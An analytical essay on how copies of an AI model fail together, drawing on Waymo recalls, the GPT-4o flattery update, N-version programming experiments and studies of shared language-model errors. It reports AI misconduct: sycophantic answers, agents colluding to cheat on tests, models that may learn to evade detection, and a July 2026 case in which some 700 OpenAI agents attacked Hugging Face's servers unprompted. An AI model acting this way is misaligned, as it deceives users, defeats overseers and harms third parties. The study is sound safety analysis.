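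Suppose a flaw makes 1 use in 1 million go wrong. A model used 10 million times a year will fail this way about 10 times a year, with the first failure after about five weeks on average. An anesthetist who gives 1,000 anesthetics a year would meet a danger that rare about once in 1,000 years. Ten thousand anesthetists would together meet it as often as the model does, but someone would then have to warn the other 9,999, and some of them would not read the warning or would forget it.

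The harm a flaw does before its repair, if failures come separately, is roughly

failures before repair = uses per day × share of uses that fail × days until repair

If the developer recognizes the flaw at the third failure and needs another 30 days to repair it, the flaw causes a total of about four failures. Without a repair, it would cause 100 in ten years. If the model were used twice as often, the third failure would come in half the time, and the total would rise only to about five. Harm per use therefore falls as use of the model grows.

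The view depends on the developer finding and fixing a flaw before it does most of its harm. This is usually possible if the first failures come one at a time, somebody notices them, and the repair works. But if the first trigger reaches 50,000 clinics in one morning, as in the earlier example, most of the damage is done before the developer learns of the flaw.

### Patching, as in aviation

In *AI Alignment is the Default*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker expects AI to become safe the way aviation did. Nobody has a grand theory of why airplanes crash. Investigators find that metal fatigue broke an engine, regulators require inspections, and the industry moves on to the next problem. Engineers also work to prevent crashes by testing, monitoring and building in redundancy. Decker thinks AI developers will work the same way, and he doubts that anyone can make a technology safe before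 it exists. His essay attacks *AI 2040*, a proposal to pause AI development once AI is highly capable and use that AI to research safety before going further.

Gizmodo's *Flying is safe thanks to data and cooperation* puts a passenger's risk of dying on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million, though it adds that AI companies mostly work on safety individually, as early aviation companies did. Metal fatigue is often a shared flaw, because aircraft of one type have the same weak part. But fatigue builds up with use, so the aircraft that have flown most tend to crack first, which gives airlines time to inspect the others. Copies of an AI model don't age, and a flaw can be equally likely to cause a failure in any of them.

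Scott Alexander replied to Decker on the blog Astral Codex Ten with a thought experiment. Decker falls into Hell, where slow and incompetent demons make him do clerical work and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. He soon does neither. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him, give them superhuman strength, and beat any that cause new problems. Beatings have worked every time so far, but they will stop working once the copies are strong enough to refuse them.

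Alexander suspects that Decker imagines AI errors as random and uncorrelated, like airplane failures. If a model instead pursued a goal its developers never intended, every copy would have that goal, and many might act on it as soon as they could get away with it. Repairs might hide the problem, because developers who penalize cheating only when they catch it may teach a model to avoid getting caught. As evidence, Alexander cites the OpenAI agents that worked together to cheat on a test in July 2026 despite ordinary safety training. But Alexander concedes that cheating learned in one kind of training task doesn't seem to spread immediately to other kinds.

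A reader who commented on Decker's essay argues that when developers train a model to answer honestly, they cannot tell whether they have changed its goals or only taught it what they expect to see. Patching is therefore most likely to work on flaws like metal fatigue, which do not depend on whether an inspector is looking. The same reader points out that *AI 2040* proposes research on real, highly capable systems, so Decker's objection to theorizing about nonexistent machines does not apply.

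### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is a good test of the optimistic view. Its cars run the same driving software, and because Waymo owns them, it can update them all without asking anyone. According to Waymo, its cars drove 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82 percent fewer, or about 180 such crashes instead of the more than 1,020 expected at the human rate over the same distance.

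Independent researchers found much the same on a smaller scale. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and finds 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The result varies by city. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4 percent higher than human drivers'. IIHS also warns that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

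This is a strong case for driverless cars if you judge by averages, but both figures count only crashes. If a car blocks an ambulance or drives through a closed lane without hitting anything, the rate stays the same. Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where its cars made some of their most serious mistakes in 2026.

The size of the fleet limits how much harm one shared failure can do. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) gives a total of 4,488 cars in November 2026. If a bad update made every car crash and injure someone on the same day, it would cause about five times as many injury crashes as the 841 Waymo calculates its cars have avoided. An update that did this to one car in five would cause roughly as many as the cars have avoided so far.

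Nothing close to that has happened, but Waymo's cars have shown shared flaws on a small scale. *Two driverless cars crash into the same truck, prompting first Waymo recall* (Cuthbertson, 2024) describes a pickup truck being towed at an odd angle in Phoenix in December 2023. One Waymo car misjudged how the truck would move and hit it, and a few minutes later a second one hit it too. Nobody was hurt, but no company could have written and sent out a fix in that time.

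### How long the repairs took

Waymo's fastest response came after an empty car failed to stop for a flooded road on April 20, 2026. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that all 3,791 affected cars had an interim update by the end of that day. No profession could retrain 3,791 people in a day. The update added weather restrictions and map changes. These apparently did not solve the problem, because Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May when its cars were entering flooded streets.

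Other repairs took much longer. From 2022, Waymo's cars sometimes failed to detect chains, gates and similar barriers, and had at least seven low-speed crashes. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* reports that Waymo had already identified the weakness when regulators asked about it in May 2024, but didn't finish repairing its cars until late December. The crashes were rare and mild, so the company may have felt little urgency.

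The school-bus flaw is the best documented. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing. Waymo's cars stopped, but some then drove on because their software determined that they were blocking the bus. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, traces this to a software release of August 20, 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo's first known case occurred on September 22, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company repaired all 3,067 cars between November 5 and 17.

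That repair was incomplete. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents came after it. They include two in Austin in January 2026 that federal accident investigators at the NTSB are examining. Waymo says it has made further improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. If the flaw is now gone, removing it took about six months from the first known case.

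Waymo's repair for freeway construction zones also failed. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that its cars drove into such zones six times in Phoenix and seven times near San Francisco in April and May 2026. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that it resumed them in July. AutoSpies counted eleven more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9. On November 5, three cars entered the same closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. This was a small shared event, because the cars had the same flaw and met the same trigger.

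| Flaw | First known case | Update or other response | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates | 2022 | All cars repaired by late December 2024 | No later crashes reported in the recall |
| School buses | September 22, 2025 | All cars updated November 5–17, 2025 | Most known incidents came later |
| Flooded roads | April 20, 2026 | Interim update the same day | Service paused in two states in May |
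| Freeway construction zones | April 2026 | Freeway rides stopped in May, resumed in July | 11 more incidents, then a ban |
| Police hand signals | May 8, 2026 | Updates from mid-September to November 6, 2026 | No later cases reported in the recall |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the department as calling the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The November incidents involved no collisions or injuries. The department stressed that the problem had come back after Waymo's corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides everywhere. It filed two recalls on November 19, and according to The Straits Times'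 *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, it was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes.

In these cases, sending out software took between a day and about two months, but writing software that worked often took longer. A human driver who understands why workers close a lane will probably recognize the next closure even if the cones are arranged differently. Waymo could change thousands of cars at once, but any changes it made before July did not prepare them for the closures they met in the fall. The optimistic view depends on one repair reaching every copy, but if that repair is inadequate, every copy still has the problem.

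### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it may go, and waits for an answer. This is a sensible precaution for a single car.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day but sent a concentrated burst of requests, which the remote workers could not answer fast enough. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 of these workers serve the worldwide fleet at any given time. If 800 cars had sent requests at once and each answer took a minute, the last car would have waited more than 11 minutes, even if every worker had handled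 only San Francisco's requests.

Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that the first signals failed around noon and caused few problems for hours. Requests rose sharply at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended rides at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of which had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96 percent of these stops.

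A crash rate would not include the robotaxi stalls, retrievals or emergency delays that followed the power cut. San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that appears to be the number of stops, since fewer than 900 cars were there. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

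The repair is good evidence for the optimistic view. Waymo set up alerts for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a region as having a blackout. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo manager as saying that cars in a marked region no longer need to send requests about dark signals. A city could not brief hundreds of taxi drivers that quickly during a power cut. But the cars now also share a dependence on the marking, so if someone marked the wrong region, or failed to mark the right one, every car there would act on the same mistake.

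The change also addressed only one of many triggers. After the power cut, Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the software and the remote staff treat every car as independent. The following summer, Waymo's cars stalled again in San Francisco's Fourth of July traffic. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies.

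### An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

The school-bus flaw began causing failures after an ordinary software release, which went out through the same channel as the later repair. A much larger case of this kind occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with them too readily, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

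OpenAI explained the failure in a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People often like agreement, so this signal probably weakened the one that had limited flattery. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they caused the failure.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who compared it with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to go ahead because the other results were good. The user comparison measured whether people liked the model, and the model's flaw was excessive flattery, so a larger trial of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident.

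OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see a problem, and late that night it reduced it by changing the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI did not say how many received a flattering answer, but the flawed model was available to most users for several days.

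Five days from first release to full reversal is fast by medical standards, since withdrawing one dangerous muscle relaxant took 19 months. But the number of people exposed matters as much as the number of days. If the flattery had led 1 in 100,000 of those weekly users into a serious mistake, such as stopping a necessary medicine, 5,000 people would have been harmed before the old version returned. Nobody knows the real figure, because someone who follows bad advice at home may never connect the result with a software update, and OpenAI would have no way to find out.

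### Staged release

Developers can limit such damage by giving an update to a small share of users first. If OpenAI had released the flattering model to 1 percent of its users and measured flattery, it could have stopped the update after reaching about 5 million people instead of up to 500 million. Releasing in stages stops a fault at the first stage if the fault shows immediately and somebody is looking for it.

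Rare faults are harder to catch. In the running example of 10 million uses a year, a 1 percent release gets about 1,900 uses in a week. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the share of uses in which the fault causes a failure.

| Share of uses that fail | Chance of seeing a failure in one week at 1 percent | Time at 1 percent for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
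| 1 in 100 | almost certain | about 1 day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 85 percent | about 11 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 2 percent | about 3 years |

A fault at the rate people accept in anesthesia would thus almost always pass a one-week trial. A longer trial or a larger first stage would help, but even with 10 percent of uses, it would take about 16 weeks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. If the failures are scattered, missing the fault does limited harm, because it causes about two failures a week at full release and the developer can repair it then.

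Staging gives much less protection against a fault whose trigger comes later. Suppose a model fails only in a citywide power cut, which happens on average once in five years. A one-week trial has about a 1 in 260 chance of including one. If it doesn't, the trial shows no failures, the update goes to everyone, and the next power cut affects every copy in the city.

Even if the power had failed during the trial, Waymo might not have found the problem. One percent of its 829 cars in San Francisco is about eight, and 70 remote workers could easily have handled requests from eight cars. The backlog appeared only because hundreds of cars sent requests at once. To find the fault in advance, Waymo would have had to simulate a blackout for the whole fleet or calculate how many requests its staff could handle.

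Staged releases also slow repairs. Waymo released its school-bus repair in steps over 12 days, and the last of the 12 traffic citations it linked to the flaw came on the tenth day. If the cars received the repair at an even pace, the delay exposed people to the old flaw as much as leaving the whole fleet unrepaired for six more days would have. Sending the repair to every car at once would have avoided that delay but risked spreading a new fault, which the August release had just shown could happen.

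A developer can sometimes go back to an older version, as OpenAI did. This works if an update introduced the fault and the old version is still available and compatible with the systems around it. It does not help with a flaw the model had all along. The remaining option is to stop using the model where it fails, as Waymo did on freeways. Waymo's customers could still take slower routes or call a human driver.

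## How often copies and different models make the same errors

Someone who stops using a faulty model needs a replacement that does not fail on the same inputs. Software engineers faced this problem in the late 1970s, when some of them proposed *N-version programming*. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs all run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, three fairly reliable programs form a system that is much more reliable than any one of them.

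The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases and then ran on a million more. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs.

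About half of the flaws appeared in more than one program, but programs with the same flaw did not always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases when numbers have limited precision. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times. Other students forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. The rest of the code, which differed between programs, helped determine which inputs triggered the mistake. Identical copies of an ordinary program have no such differences, so they would fail on exactly the same inputs.

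Supporters of N-version programming, including Avižienis, objected that better development methods would have removed most of the shared flaws. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they could find no evidence that their critics had tested for independence. A NASA-led group had since tested 20 other programs and also rejected independence.

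### The same experiment with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. Each of 23 models, running in five agent systems, attempted the program in three programming languages, for a total of 69 attempts. Twelve attempts did not deliver the required program, five programs crashed immediately, and four gave wrong answers in screening. The other 48 passed screening and ran on a million inputs.

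| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Same, if failures were independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Average failures of one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of a majority of three | about 40 | 131 |
| Same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

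Most of the joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. Part of the task is to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three, but many of the agents' programs used the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are the same if the points form a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees, but in a flat triangle the circle through all three can be far larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake gives the wrong answer.

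The published totals add up exactly if 18 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, 16 of them failed on no other inputs, and two further programs shared the remaining 10. Programs with identical failures came from different agent systems and were written in all three languages. In these tests, the 16 programs behaved like copies of one another, although different models had written them.

The ratio of 429 joint failures to the 115 predicted by independence understates the correlation. One very bad program failed on 10,469 inputs, and a program that fails so often will fail on some of the same inputs as others by chance. Without that program, independence would predict only about 31 joint failures, and there would still have been 429.

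The same program also makes voting look more effective than it is. Ron and colleagues tried every possible trio and found that a majority vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the 387 came from the one bad program. Without it, a single program fails 173 times on average and a trio about 123 times. Voting protected well against one bad program that the other two could outvote, but not when two of the three had the circle mistake, because the vote then went wrong on all 419 inputs.

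Voting worked better in the 1986 experiment, a roughly seventeenfold improvement, because the students' mistakes overlapped less. Both experiments used a single, fairly small programming task, so we can't tell from them how large the benefit would be elsewhere. Ron and colleagues also ran each combination of agent, model and language only once, so we don't know whether an agent that drew the wrong circle would draw it again.

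### Wrong answers that models share

Studies of language models have covered far more questions, usually from tests like those used in schools. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched 33 percent of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random picks.

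Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but only by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, other things being equal. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

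These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often both models are wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) counted the questions that all 67 models in a group got wrong. The models came from 21 providers and included leading models of mid-2026. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. With so few problems, the true share could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. If the models had failed independently, there would almost certainly have been no problem that all 67 got wrong. Even a calculation that accounted for the correlation between every pair of models predicted only 2.3 percent.

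Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models in a group fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and any two of them err independently. All three might be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none, and checking the models two at a time would not distinguish these cases.

Chen explains the excess with a simple model. A share s of questions defeats every model, and on the rest each model errs independently with probability a. The chance that all m models are wrong is then

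s + (1 − s)aᵐ

With s at 5 percent and a at 20 percent, one model is wrong on 24 percent of questions, two are both wrong on about 9 percent, and five are all wrong on just over 5 percent. Adding more models hardly helps after that, because the rate at which all of them are wrong can't fall below s. The beta-factor model of reactor pumps has the same kind of floor.

The share of questions that every model gets wrong depends on the test format. When Chen gave a group of models difficult multiple-choice science questions, they never all missed the same question. Without the answer options, they all missed 10 of 79 questions. In a large group, at least one model will usually guess the right option, so multiple-choice tests can hide gaps in knowledge that all the models share, and most real work has no list of options to guess from.

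But some shared errors come from faults in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 of its models answered the same 160 questions incorrectly, out of about 12,000. In at least one case, the models agreed on a "wrong" answer because the question was flawed. A few of Chen's 17 problems could be flawed too.

### How much agreement is too much?

Even unrelated models tend to err on the same questions, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two such models each err on 5 percent of easy questions and 45 percent of hard ones, and half of the questions are hard. Each errs on 25 percent overall. If every question were equally hard, both would be wrong on the same question about 6 percent of the time, but with this mix it happens about 10 percent of the time.

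*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) makes this objection to the 350-model study, which Nikhil Garg also coauthored. It reanalyzes data from the same two leaderboards, using a standard method from educational testing to estimate how hard each question is. Much of the excess agreement disappears, and for some pairs of models it turns slightly negative.

But difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own answers, so the measured excess agreement depends on which models are included. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, because any question those models all got wrong counted as hard. The excess among OpenAI's models grew as they added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions. If all available models had the same blind spot, this method would attribute their shared errors to difficulty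 and show no correlation. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of errors as independent.

Some excess agreement remains under a different baseline. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and, for each pair, used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the most agreement possible, pairs whose writing had the most similar structure scored 0.17, and the least similar pairs scored 0.09. Differences between models therefore seem to reduce shared errors without eliminating them.

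The objection is a good reason to distrust claims that models agree "too much", but it matters less to someone choosing a backup. If a hospital's two models both give the wrong dose, the backup has failed, however hard the question was. Chen's 17 problems are a count, so they don't depend on the choice of baseline. Knight and Leveson took the same position in 1986, arguing that it matters to a system's user that programs fail on the same input, not why. The reason does matter when choosing a remedy, because a differently trained model may help if the models fail together because of something they share, such as training data, but probably won't if the task is hard for any system.

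### Running one model again

To learn about copies, researchers have to give one model the same input several times. Let q be the chance that a single run fails on a particular input. The average of q over all inputs is p, the per-use failure rate, and the correlation between two runs on the same input is

r = (variance of q) ÷ p(1 − p)

If each input either always fails or never fails, r is 1. If every input has the same q, the variance is zero and the runs are independent.

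Two models with the same failure rate can make very different numbers of errors when many copies receive the same input. For example, two models might both fail in 1 use out of 100,000, one because it always fails on 1 input in 100,000 and the other because it fails 1 percent of the time on 1 input in 1,000. If a form sent to 50,000 clinics overnight is a bad input for the model in use, the first model writes 50,000 wrong summaries and the second about 500. Rerunning would also correct most of the second model's errors but none of the first's.

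Real models are somewhere in between, and often closer to the first. Chen found that the errors of repeated runs of one model had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for different models of similar accuracy. If each model is wrong on 20 percent of questions and one run has failed, the earlier formula for a second failure gives an 84 percent chance that another run of the same model will also fail, and a 54 percent chance that a different model will.

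*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) gave six models images of tangled paths and asked for a sequence of eight colors. Runs of the same model tended to succeed on the same images, with agreement ranging from 0.64 to 0.96 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42 to 74 percent of the time. With so many possible sequences, this would almost never happen by chance.

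A steady overall score is weak evidence of consistency, because changes on individual tasks can cancel out. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests models on particle physics software, ten models repeated 28 tasks five times. Their average scores varied by only about one percentage point, but in 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task, the model passed in some runs and failed in others. In the other 82.5 percent, the model either always passed or always failed, so that figure is not the share of failures that recur. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), scores moved by at most 1.6 points between runs, but the paper warns that a model can also be consistently wrong.

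Failures are far more scattered on some tasks. *SWE-Proof* (2026) asked a model to write formal specifications for software repairs and repeated the test four times. On about half of the tasks, success varied by chance from run to run, with unequal odds of success and failure.

Part of the scatter comes from deliberate randomness in how models choose words, which developers can turn down. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set this randomness to zero wherever the model allowed it. They tested 15 models on customer service and general office-style research tasks, with five runs per model on each task. Outcomes still varied, and agents that solved a task in one run often failed it in another. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on how busy the servers are, can change the course of a long task.

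Rabanser and colleagues found that some models did noticeably worse when given the same instructions in different words, even though most models coped well with technical faults such as a tool timing out. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), by contrast, strong models nearly always gave the same yes-or-no answer however the researchers rephrased a question, while weaker models' answers were closer to an even split between yes and no. The tasks may explain the difference, since wording can affect a short logic question less than a long conversation with a customer.

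Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated a model's errors into a consistent part and a scattered part, usually with at least 30 runs per question. On two benchmarks they also varied the example questions before the real one, so the scatter there includes the effect of context. The scattered share of a model's errors grew as it reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. Averaging several runs shrank the scattered part in proportion to the number of runs but left the consistent part unchanged.

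Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal. Such errors would be more scattered, and so less likely to coincide across copies. But when every copy receives the same input, scatter prevents a large shared failure only if each copy is very likely to get that input right. If a model fails on the clinics' new form half the time, 25,000 summaries are still wrong by the end of the morning.

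### From repeated runs to copies in use

A correlation of 0.80 is too high for the variance formula for a year's uses, because Chen gave every run the same questions, whereas copies in ordinary use mostly get different inputs. If 50,000 of 10 million yearly uses involve the same form and the rest have nothing in common, only about 1 pair of uses in 40,000 shares an input. The average correlation over all pairs is then 0.80 divided by 40,000, or 0.00002. Even this small correlation raises the standard deviation of the yearly total from 10 to about 140.

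This calculation assumes that the 0.80 also holds for very rare failures, but none of these studies tested that. The models in Chen's comparison were wrong on roughly one question in five. Failures that happen once in 100,000 uses might come from unusual inputs that every copy always gets wrong, or from chance errors on ordinary inputs. The number of failures would vary from year to year very differently in these two cases, and a few hundred benchmark questions are not enough to tell them apart. The studies also didn't let copies exchange messages, which can link failures even when the copies start with different inputs.

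Independence between two different models is just as hard to establish at such rates. Butler and Finelli argued this about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two models each fail on 1 input in 100,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on 1 input in 10 billion. Testers would need to run about 30 billion inputs without a joint failure to support that rate with 95 percent confidence.

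### A second model as a check

A checker is useful if it catches the errors the first model makes, and its overall accuracy can be a poor guide to whether it will. In the example above, a different model is wrong on 20 percent of all questions but on 54 percent of those the first model got wrong. A less accurate checker that was wrong on 30 percent of questions, independently of the first model, would miss fewer of the first model's mistakes. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* similarly concludes that researchers should often prefer a safety technique that fails in different circumstances to one that fails less often.

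Copies of a model tend to approve one another's mistakes, so *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from Australia's Gradient Institute, advises organizations to treat unanimous agreement between AI agents in new or ambiguous situations as a possible warning sign. It recommends adding human review and fixed rules, which are more likely to fail in different ways than the agents do.

Shared errors also distort measured failure rates. Developers often have one model grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake, and so overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. A failure rate measured by an AI judge may therefore leave out the errors that the judge shares, which would make the rate too low.

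How people use the second answer also matters. On a hard test, Chen found that a majority vote among three models of unequal quality was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. Among models of similar quality, three different ones beat three runs of the best one by only about 2.7 points.

Stopping when two systems disagree can achieve more. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps, and if their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On Swedish railways, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Neither system had to determine which program was right, because each had a safe state.

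If two AI models are each wrong on 20 percent of questions, with a correlation of 0.42, both are wrong on about 11 percent. If they give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases, as on the first leaderboard, they agree on a wrong answer to about 6 percent of all questions. The second model therefore exposes about two thirds of the first one's errors, but a person must review the roughly 23 percent of questions on which the models disagree. That may be worthwhile for medical doses, as long as the disagreements arrive steadily. If one trigger causes thousands at once, the reviewers face the same kind of backlog as Waymo's remote workers did during the power cut.

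A second model is easier to judge after the first has failed, because the operator can test it on an input that made the first one fail. In the 2026 experiment, an operator who found the circle mistake in one program and switched to another at random would have about a 36 percent chance of getting the same mistake again. Testing the possible replacements on one of the 419 bad inputs would rule out every program with the mistake, and 27 of the 30 programs left never failed.

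## The July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents: joint failure in numbers

Copies of a model that take the same test separately can share errors without affecting what the others do. In July 2026, copies of an OpenAI model did affect one another, during a security test in which OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Alexander cites this incident against Decker. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the incident from the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their work. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

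OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well AI can break into software. From July 8, about 1,200 of the agents came into contact on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no human had told them to. They got into dozens of its servers and copied some private data.

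### Two rates from the same event

| Group | Agents | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | at least 20,000 | at most 3.5 percent |
| Agents that came into contact | about 1,200 | about 58 percent |
| Agents in contact for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | over 90 percent |

The overall rate is low because few agents made contact. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, about 6 percent made contact and 58 percent of those joined the attack, for an overall rate of 3.5 percent. Agents that often made contact but rarely attacked could produce the same rate. Another 20,000 agents that never found the board would have halved the overall rate without changing the attack on Hugging Face.

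If agents had joined independently at the overall rate, a group of 533 would have included about 19 attackers, give or take four. The actual group included at least 480. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, recalls in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* having instead assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had created several helpers.

Agents that had spent hours on the board probably had more time to work than most, and more reason to cheat, so the 90 percent is not the chance that any agent would join if put in touch with others. Some of the 480 may also have taken part only briefly. On the other hand, few of the roughly 500 agents that were in contact but never joined seem to have refused. At most 53 of them belonged to the group of 533, and many of the rest had probably stopped running before the attack began.

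Contact also changed what the agents could do. Suppose an attack needs three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1 in 100 chance of making any one of them. An isolated agent makes all three about once in a million attempts, so the chance that any of 20,000 isolated agents succeeds is about 2 percent. If 700 agents share what they find, the chance that the group makes all three discoveries is more than 99 percent.

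Different agents carried out successive steps of the real attack. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, although they didn't test this. If they are right, adding up the harm 700 agents would have done separately would badly underestimate the harm they did together.

### From 20 to 90 percent in ten hours

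Early on July 11, about 20 percent of the agents on the board were already working on Hugging Face in some way. Then one agent announced a way in and another confirmed it. About ten hours later, over 90 percent had joined.

*The Hugging Face cascade*, an essay on the investigation's figures, explains this with Timur Kuran's theory of revolutions, in which each person joins once enough others have, so a population can look calm until a few people set off the rest. Suppose 1,000 agents are in contact, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving unprompted, and all the others follow once five have done so. In most trials, at most two agents would misbehave. But in about 1 trial in 270, five or more would misbehave unprompted, and the rest would follow. Someone who had watched 100 quiet trials would probably put the failure rate at about 1 in 1,000.

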